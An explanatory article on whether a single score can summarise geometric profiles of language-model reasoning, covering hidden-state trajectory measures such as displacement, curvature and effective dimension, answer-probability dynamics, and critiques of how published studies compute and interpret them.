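# Can one score summarise a geometric profile of model reasoning?

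## What a reasoning profile is and what a single score is asked to do

A geometric profile of model reasoning is a set of measurements that describe how a large language model arrives at its answers. Some describe the shape of the model's internal activity, such as how far it travels and how sharply it changes direction. Others describe the answers themselves, such as whether they stay correct when someone rewords the question. Researchers build profiles because accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, doesn't measure how the model reached its answers. People choosing between models still tend to want a single number, and the dispute is over what that number can still be used for.

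The claim that no single number can stand in for a profile appears in several forms, in papers on the inner workings of models, test theory and the measurement of prose. Many of these papers are preprints, and other groups have replicated little of the work.

### Hidden states, traces and trajectories

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. The text passes through a stack of layers, each of which produces a vector for every token. This vector is called a hidden state and is a list of numbers, often thousands long. The model uses the hidden state at the top layer to compute the probability of each possible next token.

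Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The text of these steps for one problem is the trace, which much of the literature calls the "chain of thought". A model usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so it can write a different trace if it is given the same problem again. The trajectory is the sequence of hidden states the model passes through while writing the trace. It can be pictured as a curve through a space with thousands of dimensions.

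A model's written trace and its hidden-state trajectory can progress at different rates. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) collects evidence that hidden states can encode whether an upcoming answer will be right before the text states the relevant reasoning, early enough to cut the trace short with little or no loss of performance.

Researchers also have to decide which points make up the curve. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) uses the top-layer state at every token. *Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same states but keeps only the eight directions in which correct and incorrect traces differ most. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) draws a separate trajectory for each layer. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one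 point per reasoning step, and its definition lets the points come from a text-encoding model that did none of the reasoning. Two papers that report curvature may therefore describe quite different curves.

### Two meanings of "geometric"

In the papers just mentioned, geometry mostly means the shape of trajectories. Displacement is how far a trajectory ends from where it began, and curvature is how sharply it changes direction from step to step. Zhou and colleagues give evidence that shape may carry information. They wrote the same logical arguments on different topics and in different languages. The positions of the resulting points grouped by topic, while the direction of movement and curvature matched between arguments with the same logical form.

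Some properties of shape can be measured only across a collection of trajectories. Anderson, for example, counted the dimensions needed to capture 95% of the spread in a large set of trajectories. For legal problems, the count fell from 501 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 274 in a 70-billion-parameter one, while for mathematics it stayed at 501.

Other researchers use the word for a map on which each model is a point. On the simplest map, the axes are abilities that can be measured without looking inside the model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a "cognitive profile" of this kind with ten faculties. An axis can also be an invariance, which means giving the same answer, or an equally correct one, when a problem is restated without changing its meaning. *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models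 for Geometry* (2026), where geometry is the school subject, poses each problem in Euclidean, coordinate and vector form. It then divides the problems a model solves in any one form into those it solves in all three and a "fragile" remainder. Two models might both solve 70% of the problems in coordinate form, while one solves 65% in all three forms and the other 30%.

*JE-IRT* (Yao, Jarvis and colleagues, 2025) also places questions on the map. A question's direction from the origin represents its subject, and its distance from the origin represents its difficulty. A model's ability on a question is how far the model's vector extends in the question's direction. The predicted chance of success rises the further that ability exceeds the difficulty. The map comes only from the wording of the questions and records of right and wrong answers. Its axes are not labelled in advance, but the researchers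 later found a direction that tracked arithmetic, even in questions about virology.

Another variant maps a model's outputs. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a model's instability by the distance between its responses to two wordings of the same question. The framework excludes logic, arithmetic and code because changing a single character in them can reverse the meaning, so it leaves out much of what people usually call reasoning.

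Ma and colleagues combine the two meanings. They plot each model as a point on three axes. Two summarise the model's trajectories by how many dimensions they really occupy and how much varied information they hold, and the third is performance on reasoning tests. The better models cluster in one region, with few dimensions and much information.

### What a profile has already left out

A profile is the ordered list of values that a trace or a model has on several properties. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) define an unusually explicit one, using answer probabilities instead of hidden states. Every 16 tokens, they let the model finish the trace from that point 16 times and count how often each answer appears. They compute seven numbers from the resulting sequence, including how many answers stay in contention, how often the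 leading answer changes, and how late in the trace one answer reaches at least 80% of the probability and stays there.

Each of these numbers summarises a whole trace. Jiang and colleagues measure displacement as the straight-line distance between the ends of the trajectory, divided by the number of tokens. Their curvature is an average over the tokens in between, so one sharp turn and many slight ones can produce the same value. They compute both measures from the top layer alone. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) reports that sharp hotspots in particular layers help separate correct from incorrect trajectories in reasoning models. Averaging over layers could obscure these hotspots.

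Profiling a model rather than a single trace requires another round of averaging, over traces and problems. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues measured how much variation this averaging hides, using sixteen models on four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). For the moment of commitment, expressed as a fraction of the trace, the standard deviation was 0.16 between models and 0.32 between traces by the same model on the same benchmark. Variation within one model and benchmark was the largest component for all seven numbers, making up between about half and nearly nine tenths of the total variance.

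The researchers conclude that a model has no single characteristic profile on a task. That seems right, but the figure needs careful interpretation because they drew one trace per question and estimated each set of answer probabilities from only 16 completions. The variation therefore mixes real differences between questions with random differences between traces and estimation error. Averaging removes all three, even though some of the variation is worth keeping.

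Averaging over problems can also cancel results that point in opposite directions. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) tested Mistral-7B after training that steered it towards preferred answers. At one training setting, its logic score was +0.04, just on the passing side of zero, but the three test items behind that score were +2.38, −0.62 and −1.62. Three items are very few, but averages over more items can cancel opposing results in the same way. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026) deals with the problem by storing results on individual queries beside each domain score, along with the uncertainty and a record of which queries nobody has run. Two models with similar coding scores may have different strengths, such as writing code and debugging it.

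So several reductions have already taken place before anyone proposes to reduce a model's profile to one number. Anyone who objects to this last reduction should explain why the earlier ones were acceptable.

### Three jobs for one number

A scalar score is a single number computed from a profile or a set of test results. The aggregation rule is the formula that turns a profile into a score, such as the mean or the minimum. Whether the rule loses information that matters depends on what the score is used for.

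If a score is meant to let readers recover the profile, information is lost whenever two different profiles receive the same score. Any ordinary formula must give some different profiles the same score, and even summaries much richer than one number have this problem. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that a full record of a model's uncertainty throughout a trace is not enough to identify which answers it was weighing. For example, a model that gives 80% to the answer 12 and 20% to the answer 18 is exactly as uncertain as one that gives 20% to 12 and 80% to 18. Few people need to recover a profile from a score, though, because whoever computed the score had the profile and could have published it.

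**Ranking models.** Some pairs of models are easy to rank. Suppose that we measure invariance and displacement, each scaled so that 1 is best. Model A has 0.80 and 0.60, model B has 0.70 and 0.50, and model C has 0.55 and 0.90. A dominates B, which means that it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. Any score that rises with both properties will put A above B, and the order loses nothing. Between A and C there is no dominance. The mean favours C, by 0.725 to 0.70, and the minimum favours A, by 0.60 to 0.55. Loss in a ranking is an order of this second sort, which comes from the rule and has no basis in the profiles alone. (Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use "dominant" for the answer a model currently favours, which is unrelated.)

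Dominance also assumes that everyone agrees which direction is better. People can easily agree on this for invariance, but often not for properties of shape. Ma and colleagues argue that a trajectory should occupy few dimensions, but they also warn that too much compression makes reasoning brittle, so lower is better only up to a point. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues go further and conclude that no profile suits every objective, because their most accurate cases and their shortest traces had nearly opposite profiles. The short traces averaged 56 tokens and had 18.6% accuracy, against 78.8% for the accurate group. Hardly anyone would accept that loss of accuracy for shorter traces, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds.

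**Predicting one outcome.** Here, loss means the extra error from predicting with the score instead of the whole profile, and it can be zero. Jiang and colleagues feed displacement and curvature into a statistical model that returns the probability that a trace is correct. If that probability is accurate, the two original values add no information about whether the trace is correct. They would still help someone find out what went wrong, because a trace that stalls and a trace that veers about could receive the same probability.

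One profile may call for different scores for different jobs. Kompaneets (2026), in *A Geometric Profile of Semantic Information in Text*, gives the most explicit example, although the profile describes texts rather than model reasoning. Its three properties are novelty, breadth and the connectedness of ideas. Kompaneets recommends one score for ranking texts and another for uses where the score must stay stable under paraphrase. The ranking score passed 25 of 28 checks on whether it ranked texts sensibly, while the stabler score passed 21. However, when Kompaneets paraphrased a passage about a sorting algorithm, the ranking score changed by about 21% and the stabler score by about 6%.

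### The claim and the case against it

Kompaneets also states the strongest form of the claim as a theorem that no score in a broad family can have more than one of three desirable qualities: stability when texts are paraphrased or joined, reliable ordering, and comparability between different text encoders. One step of the proof relies on the benchmark results just described, so the result is not purely mathematical.

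Yao and colleagues make an empirical version of the claim about models. They fitted a standard test-theory model, which gives each language model one ability score, to the answers of 112 models on 10 benchmarks. On many questions the supposedly abler models were no more likely to succeed, and on some they were less likely. Models with higher overall accuracy also regularly missed questions that weaker ones had solved. This second finding is weaker evidence, because in test theory an abler model has only a better chance on each question and can still miss many of them.

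Some papers that seem to support this case object to something else. The scalars in the title *Beyond Scalars* are confidence values, such as the probability a model gives to its last token. Jiang and colleagues say these values leave out how the reasoning developed. They do not object to composite scores as such, and their own method ends by computing one.

The opposing view is that a well-chosen score keeps most of the information people need. Ma and colleagues combine three properties into a "reasoning health score" and report that it ranks models almost as reasoning benchmarks do, with rank correlations above 0.9. Their models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, so differences in size might explain much of that agreement. They present the score as a complement to benchmarks. There is similar evidence from test results alone. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*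 (2025) concludes that the leaderboard it examines appears to rank models on a single characteristic, much like the general factor psychologists find in human test scores.

Defenders of a single score seldom claim that it captures everything. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigns each model one capability value and finds that these values predict benchmark scores well, but says that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which tries to make artificial general intelligence measurable, gives GPT-5 both an overall score of 57% and a ten-part profile, which it calls "jagged" because the parts are so uneven. Long-term memory storage is among the weakest parts.

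## How geometric properties are computed from a reasoning trajectory

Researchers calculate the geometric properties of a trajectory from a list of vectors. They choose which hidden states go into the list, sometimes rescale them, apply a formula for each property, and average the results over tokens, traces or problems. The choice of hidden states and any rescaling can affect the result as much as the formula does.

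### Recording and rescaling the states

Both Anderson and Jiang et al. start from top-layer states, but they collect them under different conditions. Anderson had two Llama models write up to 512 tokens, always taking the most probable next token, then ran the resulting text through the model again to record the states, starting at the last token of the prompt. Jiang et al. sampled ten traces per question from reasoning models, allowed up to 16,384 tokens, and discarded unfinished traces. If Anderson's limit cut a trace short, the last recorded state is not the end of the reasoning.

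In raw hidden states, a few coordinates can vary far more than the rest and dominate every distance, even if they have little effect on what the model writes. Jiang and colleagues correct for this with the model's unembedding matrix, the table of weights that turns a top-layer state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They transform the states so that the distance between two of them equals the distance between their lists of token scores. A long step then means that the scores changed a lot. The model's predictions usually changed too, but not always, because adding the same amount to every score moves the state without changing any probabilities.

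### Four formulas and three short paths

Let $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_T$ be the recorded states and let $v_t = z_t - z_{t-1}$ be the step that leads to state $t$. Double bars stand for the length of a vector. Displacement is the straight-line distance from the first state to the last:

$$D = \lVert z_T - z_0 \rVert$$

Directness is displacement divided by the total distance travelled. It is 1 for a straight path and 0 for a path that ends where it began:

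$$R = \frac{\lVert z_T - z_0 \rVert}{\sum_t \lVert v_t \rVert}$$

Curvature depends on the angle $\theta_t$ between one step and the next. A simple measure is $1 - \cos\theta_t$, which is 0 for no turn, 1 for a right angle and 2 for a complete reversal. Jiang and colleagues use a different formula in their experiments:

$$\kappa_t = \frac{\sqrt{\lVert v_t\rVert^2 \lVert a_t\rVert^2 - (v_t\cdot a_t)^2}}{\lVert v_t\rVert^3}, \qquad a_t = v_{t+1}-v_t$$

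The denominator also includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. Without it, the formula simplifies to $\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert \sin\theta_t / \lVert v_t\rVert^2$, so the value depends on the step lengths as well as the angle.

Effective dimension is the number of directions a set of points really occupies, which Anderson takes to be the number that capture 95% of the spread. The first is the direction along which the points spread most, the second is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots, \lambda_d$ are the variances along these directions, the formula is:

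$$d_{95} = \min\left\{k : \frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d} \ge 0.95\right\}$$

Three small paths in two dimensions show how the measures behave. Each has three steps of length 1.

| Path | Displacement | Directness | Mean of 1 − cos θ | Mean curvature, Jiang and colleagues' formula | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight: (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (3,0) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
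| Turning: (0,0), (1,0), (1,1), (0,1) | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Back and forth: (0,0), (1,0), (0,0), (1,0) | 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The straight path ends at a distance of 3 from its start without turning, while the turning path makes two right-angle turns and ends at a distance of 1. Anyone who wants trajectories to go far and keep their direction will prefer the straight path, whichever of the two curvature measures they use.

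The back-and-forth path is more troublesome because it reverses direction twice, yet its curvature on Jiang and colleagues' formula is 0, since the sine of 180 degrees is 0. If displacement and this curvature were the only two properties, it would dominate the turning path, or at least tie with it on one and beat it on the other. Exact reversals are unlikely in a space with many dimensions, but with steps of equal length, any turn sharper than a right angle also gets a lower curvature than a right angle. The paper's theoretical case for curvature uses $1 - \cos\theta_t$ instead, so the proofs don't directly cover the quantity used in the experiments.

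Doubling every coordinate of the turning path doubles its displacement, leaves its directness unchanged, and lowers its curvature on the longer formula from 1 to 0.5. Jiang and colleagues describe that formula as scale-invariant, but its value changes under this uniform scaling. Stretching a single coordinate can even reverse the order of the two paths' displacements. If we multiply only the second coordinate by ten, the turning path ends 10 from its start, while the straight path still ends 3 from its own. Rescaling the hidden states is meant to solve this problem, which also makes displacements hard to compare between models with different internal scales.

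### Displacement and curvature as signs of a correct answer

After the transformation described above, Jiang and colleagues' method, TRACED, further reduces the data to eight dimensions, using traces already marked as correct or incorrect. For each group, they measure how large the steps are in every direction. They scale the two sets of measurements to the same overall size, subtract the incorrect set from the correct set, and keep the eight directions with the largest differences. They then compute displacement per token and mean curvature within those eight dimensions.

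They tested the method on two reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking) and two ordinary chat models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), all with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Four of the six datasets have strict solutions: school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), the application of theorems (TheoremQA) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The other two are about social situations (Social IQA) and the morals of fables (Understanding Fables). They sampled 1,000 items from each dataset and held out a fifth for testing, keeping all traces of a question on the same side of the split. A program checked the answers, and a larger Llama model judged the ambiguous ones.

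The main measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct trace gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. TRACED's AUROC ranges from 0.62, for Qwen2.5 on fables, to 0.87, for the DeepSeek model on TheoremQA. Of the seven rival methods, three use only the probabilities of the model's tokens, two are classifiers trained directly on hidden states, and two are earlier methods based on the shape or motion of hidden states.

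TRACED has the highest AUROC in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, but in 11 of those 21 it leads by less than 0.01. For the DeepSeek model on MATH, it scores 0.749 and the best classifier scores 0.747, with intervals of about ±0.017. The gain on GPQA is much more convincing, at 0.830 against 0.759. The two properties clearly carry information about correctness, usually about as much as a classifier can find directly in the hidden states. When Jiang and colleagues tested each property alone on GPQA with the DeepSeek model, displacement reached 0.781 and curvature 0.724.

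In these results, correct traces tend to have higher displacement and lower curvature. The displacement result should be read with caution because the eight directions are those in which correct traces take relatively large steps, which makes it less surprising that correct traces also travel further in them. The paper's own comparison partly answers this objection, because it shows that most of the signal was present before the directions were selected. Without the eight-direction stage, the DeepSeek model's AUPR, another measure of how well a score picks out correct traces, fell only from 0.661 to 0.624 on GPQA and from 0.828 to 0.813 on GSM8K.

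They also examined how displacement grows with trace length. In correct traces from the DeepSeek model, it grew roughly as the number of tokens to the power 0.82, and in incorrect ones to the power 0.53. A straight path would give 1, and a random walk, in which each step is independent of the last, would give 0.5. They conclude that incorrect reasoning wanders. Both powers are below 1, so displacement per token falls with length even in correct traces.

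To explain the curvature, Jiang and colleagues labelled each token by which of three word lists the model scored highest at that point. "Wait" and "recheck" count as reflection, "but" and "alternatively" as exploration, and "therefore", "so" and "first" as certainty. Incorrect traces went from exploration back to reflection 37% of the time, against 25% for correct traces. These moves had the highest curvature, and the researchers call the pattern a "hesitation loop". The labels are rather generous, though, because a model that orders its steps with "first" and "then" counts as certain whether or not it has grounds to be.

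The subject also affects how much curvature is too much. Correct traces for mathematics had curvatures in a narrow range, while correct traces for social and narrative questions had a long tail of high values. A cut-off that suits mathematics would therefore reject many correct social and narrative traces. Jiang and colleagues avoid a fixed cut-off by fitting the method to each domain's data.

### From two properties to one probability

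TRACED's last stage turns the two properties back into a scalar score. Picture each trace as a point on a graph with displacement on one axis and curvature on the other. The correct traces form one cloud of points and the incorrect traces form another. Jiang and colleagues describe each cloud with a Gaussian distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve, which gives the density of correct traces, $f_1$, and of incorrect traces, $f_0$, at any point on the graph. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a trace with displacement $M$ and curvature $K$ is correct:

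$$P(\text{correct} \mid M, K) = \frac{\pi f_1(M,K)}{\pi f_1(M,K) + (1-\pi) f_0(M,K)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of traces one expects to be correct before looking at their geometry. The researchers set it to one half. With this value, if correct traces are three times as dense as incorrect ones at some point on the graph, the probability that a trace there is correct is 0.75. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the probability at the same point should be about 0.96.

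The value of $\pi$ therefore has to be right if the number is used as a probability, but not if it is only used to rank traces, because changing $\pi$ moves all the probabilities in the same direction and keeps their order. When only 10% of the test traces were correct, the DeepSeek model's average AUROC fell from 0.806 to 0.742. Jiang and colleagues attribute this fall to the fixed value of $\pi$, but AUROC depends only on order, so the fall must have another cause.

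Because the formula gives each cloud its own spread, it can also penalise a trace for having too little curvature as well as too much. As an invented example that ignores displacement, suppose correct traces have an average curvature of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and incorrect traces an average of 2 with a standard deviation of 1. A trace with curvature 1 then has an 89% chance of being correct, while a trace with curvature 0 has almost none because it is so far outside the correct cloud. If lower curvature counts as better, the score violates dominance. This may be reasonable in a prediction, since an unnaturally smooth trace could be a sign of a problem, but it would be odd in a measure of quality.

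Jiang and colleagues combined the same two properties into another score, which can't behave in this way. They put displacement and curvature on a common scale, then subtracted curvature from displacement. They gave the score a small weight as an extra reward while training two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. On GSM8K, the model with 0.5 billion parameters reached 44.0%, against 39.7% with the usual reward alone, and the one with 1.5 billion reached 71.2%, against 67.8%. They describe these experiments as preliminary. More displacement always raises this score and more curvature always lowers it, even on a problem where the model should change course sharply.

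### Effective dimension, model size and difficulty

Anderson instead studies how the geometry changes with model size and problem domain. The study covers six measures, four domains and two model sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), giving 48 values. Compactness is based on effective dimension, with fewer dimensions giving a higher value. Intrinsic dimension is estimated from the distances between neighbouring points, which can detect a curved surface that $d_{95}$ would miss. Alignment measures how closely the displacements of different traces point in the same direction, with 1 meaning that all of them do. The silhouette score measures how cleanly the points fall into separate clusters. The global-to-local ratio divides the effective dimension of the whole collection by that of a typical single trajectory, though Anderson's chart shows the inverse. Coherence is the average cosine of the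 angle between successive steps.

| Domain | Problems | Effective dimension, 8B → 70B | Alignment, 8B → 70B | Global-to-local ratio, 8B → 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5,000 | 501 → 274 | 0.72 → 0.94 | 9.82 → 0.98 |
| Science | 500 | 237 → 235 | up by 0.15 | 4.65 → 1.03 |
| Code | 164 | 115 → 92 | 0.46 → 0.63 | 1.12 → 1.10 |
| Mathematics | 7,473 | 501 → 501 | 0.96 → 0.95 | 9.82 → 9.82 |

Anderson sees three effects of scale. Legal reasoning "crystallises" into fewer dimensions and a common direction. Science and mathematics stay "liquid", with little change in their dimensions. Anderson describes code as a "lattice" of separate strategies because its silhouette score rises from 0.13 to 0.42, the highest in the study.

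This is hard to accept as it stands, partly because the effective dimension in the table, the intrinsic dimension and the silhouette score come only from the starting state of each trajectory. They describe how the model represents 5,000 court opinions before it begins to write, not how it reasons about them. Alignment, coherence and the local part of the ratio do use what happens after the model begins to write.

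The number of problems also matters. The 164 code problems give 164 points, which can't spread over more than 163 dimensions, so code was bound to look compact beside mathematics, which had 7,473 problems. Anderson lists differences in dataset size among the study's limitations.

The value 501 is suspicious because it appears three times, for legal problems at 8 billion parameters and for mathematics at both sizes. The ratios also imply the same local dimension, 51, in four of the eight conditions. A program that computes at most 500 directions, and reports one more if those fail to reach 95%, would produce 501, and a limit of 50 would produce 51. If that happened, the true values for mathematics might have differed greatly between the two sizes without the table showing it. The fall in the legal ratio from 9.82 to 0.98, which Anderson interprets as the untangling of a folded surface, would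 also need another explanation. The effective dimension of the collection fell by less than half, so most of the change in the ratio comes from the local dimension, which rose from 51 to about 280.

Coherence was between −0.40 and −0.42 in all eight conditions, so the average turn was sharper than a right angle. Anderson suggests that this zigzag comes from the design of the network, but random scatter could be a simpler explanation. If every state were an independent random point around a fixed centre, successive steps would have an average cosine of about −0.5, because a point far out on one side is usually followed by a step back towards the middle. We should expect a good deal of scatter between successive top-layer states, since the next token can be a comma, a digit or a noun. The sharp turns also differ greatly from the theory in Jiang and colleagues' paper, where the turns in correct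 reasoning shrink towards zero. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measure different spaces, but the smooth path of a correct argument isn't visible in the raw states.

Anderson doesn't test any of the six measures against whether the answers were right, so the study doesn't establish whether high or low values are better. Anderson treats high alignment and few dimensions as signs of order in legal reasoning, but treats separate clusters as a good sign in code. Anderson does test whether the geometry makes the end of a trace predictable. For legal problems and the 8-billion-parameter model, Anderson trained a network to predict the last hidden state from the beginning of the trajectory. A decoder recovered the model's answer from the predicted state 63.6% of the time, about ten percentage points above the baseline. Predicting answers this way could save computation,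 but a predictable answer can still be wrong.

*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues, 2026) links effective dimension to problem difficulty. In tests on 86 competition mathematics problems with three Qwen2.5 models, harder problems produced trajectories with a higher effective dimension. Effective dimension alone separated harder from easier problems with an AUROC of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.96 for the models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters respectively. A high value describes the task and is neither good nor bad in itself, since a model may be right to spread over many dimensions on a hard problem. Harder problems also tend to produce longer traces, which have more room to spread.

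To predict correctness, Masoomi and colleagues used seven other features: the mean position of the states, how widely the positions vary, the first state, the last state, the mean velocity, the mean speed and how much the speed varies. Speed is the length of a step, and velocity also includes its direction. The steps add up to the vector from start to finish, so the length of the mean velocity is the displacement per token, and dividing that by the mean speed gives directness. Computed from only the first 20% of the tokens, the seven features predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.88. Several of them are whole vectors, so the prediction can use the trajectory's location as well as its shape. A feature like position has no fixed good direction, because it depends on the coordinates of a particular model.

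Measures with similar names can also move in opposite directions. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* reports that better reasoning strategies consistently lower a model's intrinsic dimensionality, which is the smallest number of dimensions of the model needed to reach a given accuracy on a task. This quantity is measured for a combination of model, task and strategy, not for a single trajectory, so the result doesn't show that trajectories with fewer dimensions are better. A hard problem may need a trajectory with many dimensions, even if a good way of writing out the steps makes the task as a whole easier to learn.

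### Movement among possible answers

The answer probabilities that Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues track give similar measures without hidden states. Let $p_k(a)$ be the probability of answer $a$ at checkpoint $k$, with a checkpoint every 16 tokens. Their measure of breadth is the effective number of answers still in contention:

$$S_k = \exp\left(-\sum_a p_k(a)\log p_k(a)\right)$$

Two equally likely answers give exactly 2, and a split of 80% to 20% gives 1.65. For motion, they measure how much probability moves between answers from one checkpoint to the next, and add up these amounts over the trace:

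$$V = \sum_k \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|p_{k+1}(a)-p_k(a)\right|$$

Directness is the same half-sum between the first and last checkpoints, divided by the total movement $V$. Suppose the only candidates are 12 and 18, and the probability of 18 rises from 10% to 40% and then to 90%. The movements of 0.3 and 0.5 add up to 0.8, which is also the change from start to finish, so directness is 1. If the probability starts at 90%, drops to 40% and returns to 90%, the total movement is 1 but the change from start to finish is 0, so directness is 0. Another number measures whether the movement is spread evenly along the trace or happens in one jump.

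Estimating each set of probabilities from 16 completions adds some false motion. If the true split stays at 50/50, two successive estimates will still differ by 0.14 on average. Over a 240-token trace with 15 intervals between checkpoints, this adds up to about 2.1 units of false motion. The sampling error is smaller when the model is nearly certain, so it may explain some of the link between narrow breadth and little motion. False motion also lengthens the path, which lowers directness.

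Whether a higher or lower value of a property is better can depend on whether the aim is accuracy or brevity. Measured in standard deviations from the task average, the most accurate cases were 0.83 below it on breadth and 0.85 below it on motion per checkpoint, while the shortest traces were 1.09 and 1.23 above it. On directness, the accurate cases were close to the average (−0.14) and the short traces were well above it (+1.30). On this evidence, directness is more a sign of a short trace than of an accurate one. A trace of 56 tokens has only about five checkpoints, which leaves few opportunities to go back.

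Training also changes the profile. In six pairs of models that differed only in whether they had been tuned to follow instructions, the tuned versions had less breadth, less motion and higher accuracy. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes token choice more random, increased breadth and motion, but accuracy rose in some models and fell in others. Low breadth therefore often accompanies high accuracy but does not reliably indicate it.

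Whether a movement is good can also depend on which answer is correct, and the profile doesn't include that. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sort traces by what happens to the correct answer. In a "rescue", some other answer leads at first and the correct one leads at the end. In an "escape", the correct answer leads at first and then loses its lead for good. A trace that moves steadily from 12 to 18 is a rescue if the correct answer is 18 and an escape if it is 12, with the same breadth, motion and directness in both cases.

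## Whether the properties measure different things

A profile is useful only if its properties carry different information. If displacement, directness and curvature rise and fall together, averaging them loses very little. Even if they vary separately, the profile may add nothing, because the variation could be noise or a side effect of something simpler, such as the trace's length.

The usual first step is to compute the correlation $r$ between two properties, which runs from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of variance they have in common. If the properties are on the same scale and $r$ is not negative, their average keeps $(1+r)/2$ of the total variance, which is 97.5% when $r$ is 0.95 and 50% when $r$ is 0.

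Published profiles fall at both ends of this range. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) rates traces on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. The first three correlate with each other at 0.90 to 0.98, and ranking models by faithfulness alone gives almost the same order as using all four (a rank correlation of 0.994). Factuality is more separate, correlating with the others at 0.35 to 0.61, so two scores would capture most of the information in the four. Some traces scored 5 on factuality because every claim was grounded in the problem, but 2 or less on faithfulness and utility because the reasoning had collapsed into repetition.

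*LongForge* (2026), which measures the reasoning in training data for long documents, reports the opposite. Across 6,834 samples, the strongest correlation between breadth, depth, correctness and completeness is −0.253, or 6.4% of variance in common. The paper concludes that none of the four can stand in for another. The sample is large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, but errors of measurement also push correlations towards zero:

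$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x \rho_y}$$

Here $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, the share of each one's variance that isn't error. Two measures of the same property would correlate at only 0.25 if each had a reliability of 0.25. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that two properties differ until someone has checked how reliable each measure is.

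The correlation between depth and correctness is −0.253, which reflects that a longer chain is more likely to contain an unsupported step. Length alone could produce this effect. If each step has a 2% chance of being unsupported, the chance that a chain contains at least one unsupported step is about 10% for 5 steps and 33% for 20 steps.

### The length of the trace

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) shows that length causes a similar problem for hidden-state trajectories. A random walk of $N$ equal steps ends roughly $\sqrt{N}$ steps from its start, so its directness is about $1/\sqrt{N}$. That is 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000, even though the walk moves in the same way throughout. Harder problems usually lead to longer traces, so their trajectories look less direct even if the model reasons about them in the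 same way.

The researchers paired each of six reasoning models with an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same family and size. They gave the models 500 problems in each of competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false can meet a set of logical conditions. They estimated each problem's difficulty from the results of 32 models. They recorded the hidden state at every tenth token in five layers, usually over five attempts per problem.

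To adjust for length, they fitted a line for each model and layer that predicts directness $D$ from the number of tokens $N$:

$$D = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N + \varepsilon$$

The residual $\varepsilon$ is how much more or less direct a trajectory is than its length would predict. They correlated this residual, instead of $D$ itself, with difficulty. For reasoning models on programming problems, the median rank correlation was −0.73 before the adjustment and +0.41 after it. The adjusted medians for all the models were:

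| Problems | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Gjølbye and colleagues describe this as a reversal in all three domains. That overstates the result for mathematics, where the reasoning models end up near zero and the ordinary ones stay slightly negative. In satisfiability the reversal is about equally strong in both kinds of model, so reasoning training can't explain it. The two groups differ clearly only in programming, where the difference is present at all five layers and within the first 10% of the trace.

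The researchers applied the same adjustment to curvature variability, the standard deviation of curvature along a trajectory. In reasoning models, curvature varied less on harder programming problems (−0.52), while in ordinary models variability was unrelated to difficulty (−0.02). On satisfiability problems, the figure was −0.07 for both groups.

How far these results can be trusted depends on whether the fitted line has the right shape. Suppose directness is exactly $1/\sqrt{N}$. Traces of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps then have directness of 0.100, 0.032 and 0.010. The best straight line against $\log N$ leaves residuals of +0.008, −0.016 and +0.008, so the longest trace looks unusually direct for its length only because the line is the wrong shape. The researchers checked for leftover dependence on length with a rank correlation, which could easily miss this U-shaped pattern.

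They also repeated the analysis with three other corrections. Predicting directness from $1/\sqrt{N}$, which would remove the error in this example, gave results that agreed closely with the main ones (a rank correlation of 0.96). Taking the logarithm of directness as well as length gave no agreement (−0.003), and comparing only traces of similar length gave a correlation of −0.62, meaning that cases with high values under the main correction tended to have low values under this one. They report that the gap between reasoning and ordinary models on programming remains under all four corrections, but the size of the effect on directness is unsettled. Results for curvature variability were more consistent, with correlations of 0.96, 0.95 and 0.50, but its median for reasoning models on programming still shrank to −0.02 when comparing traces of similar length.

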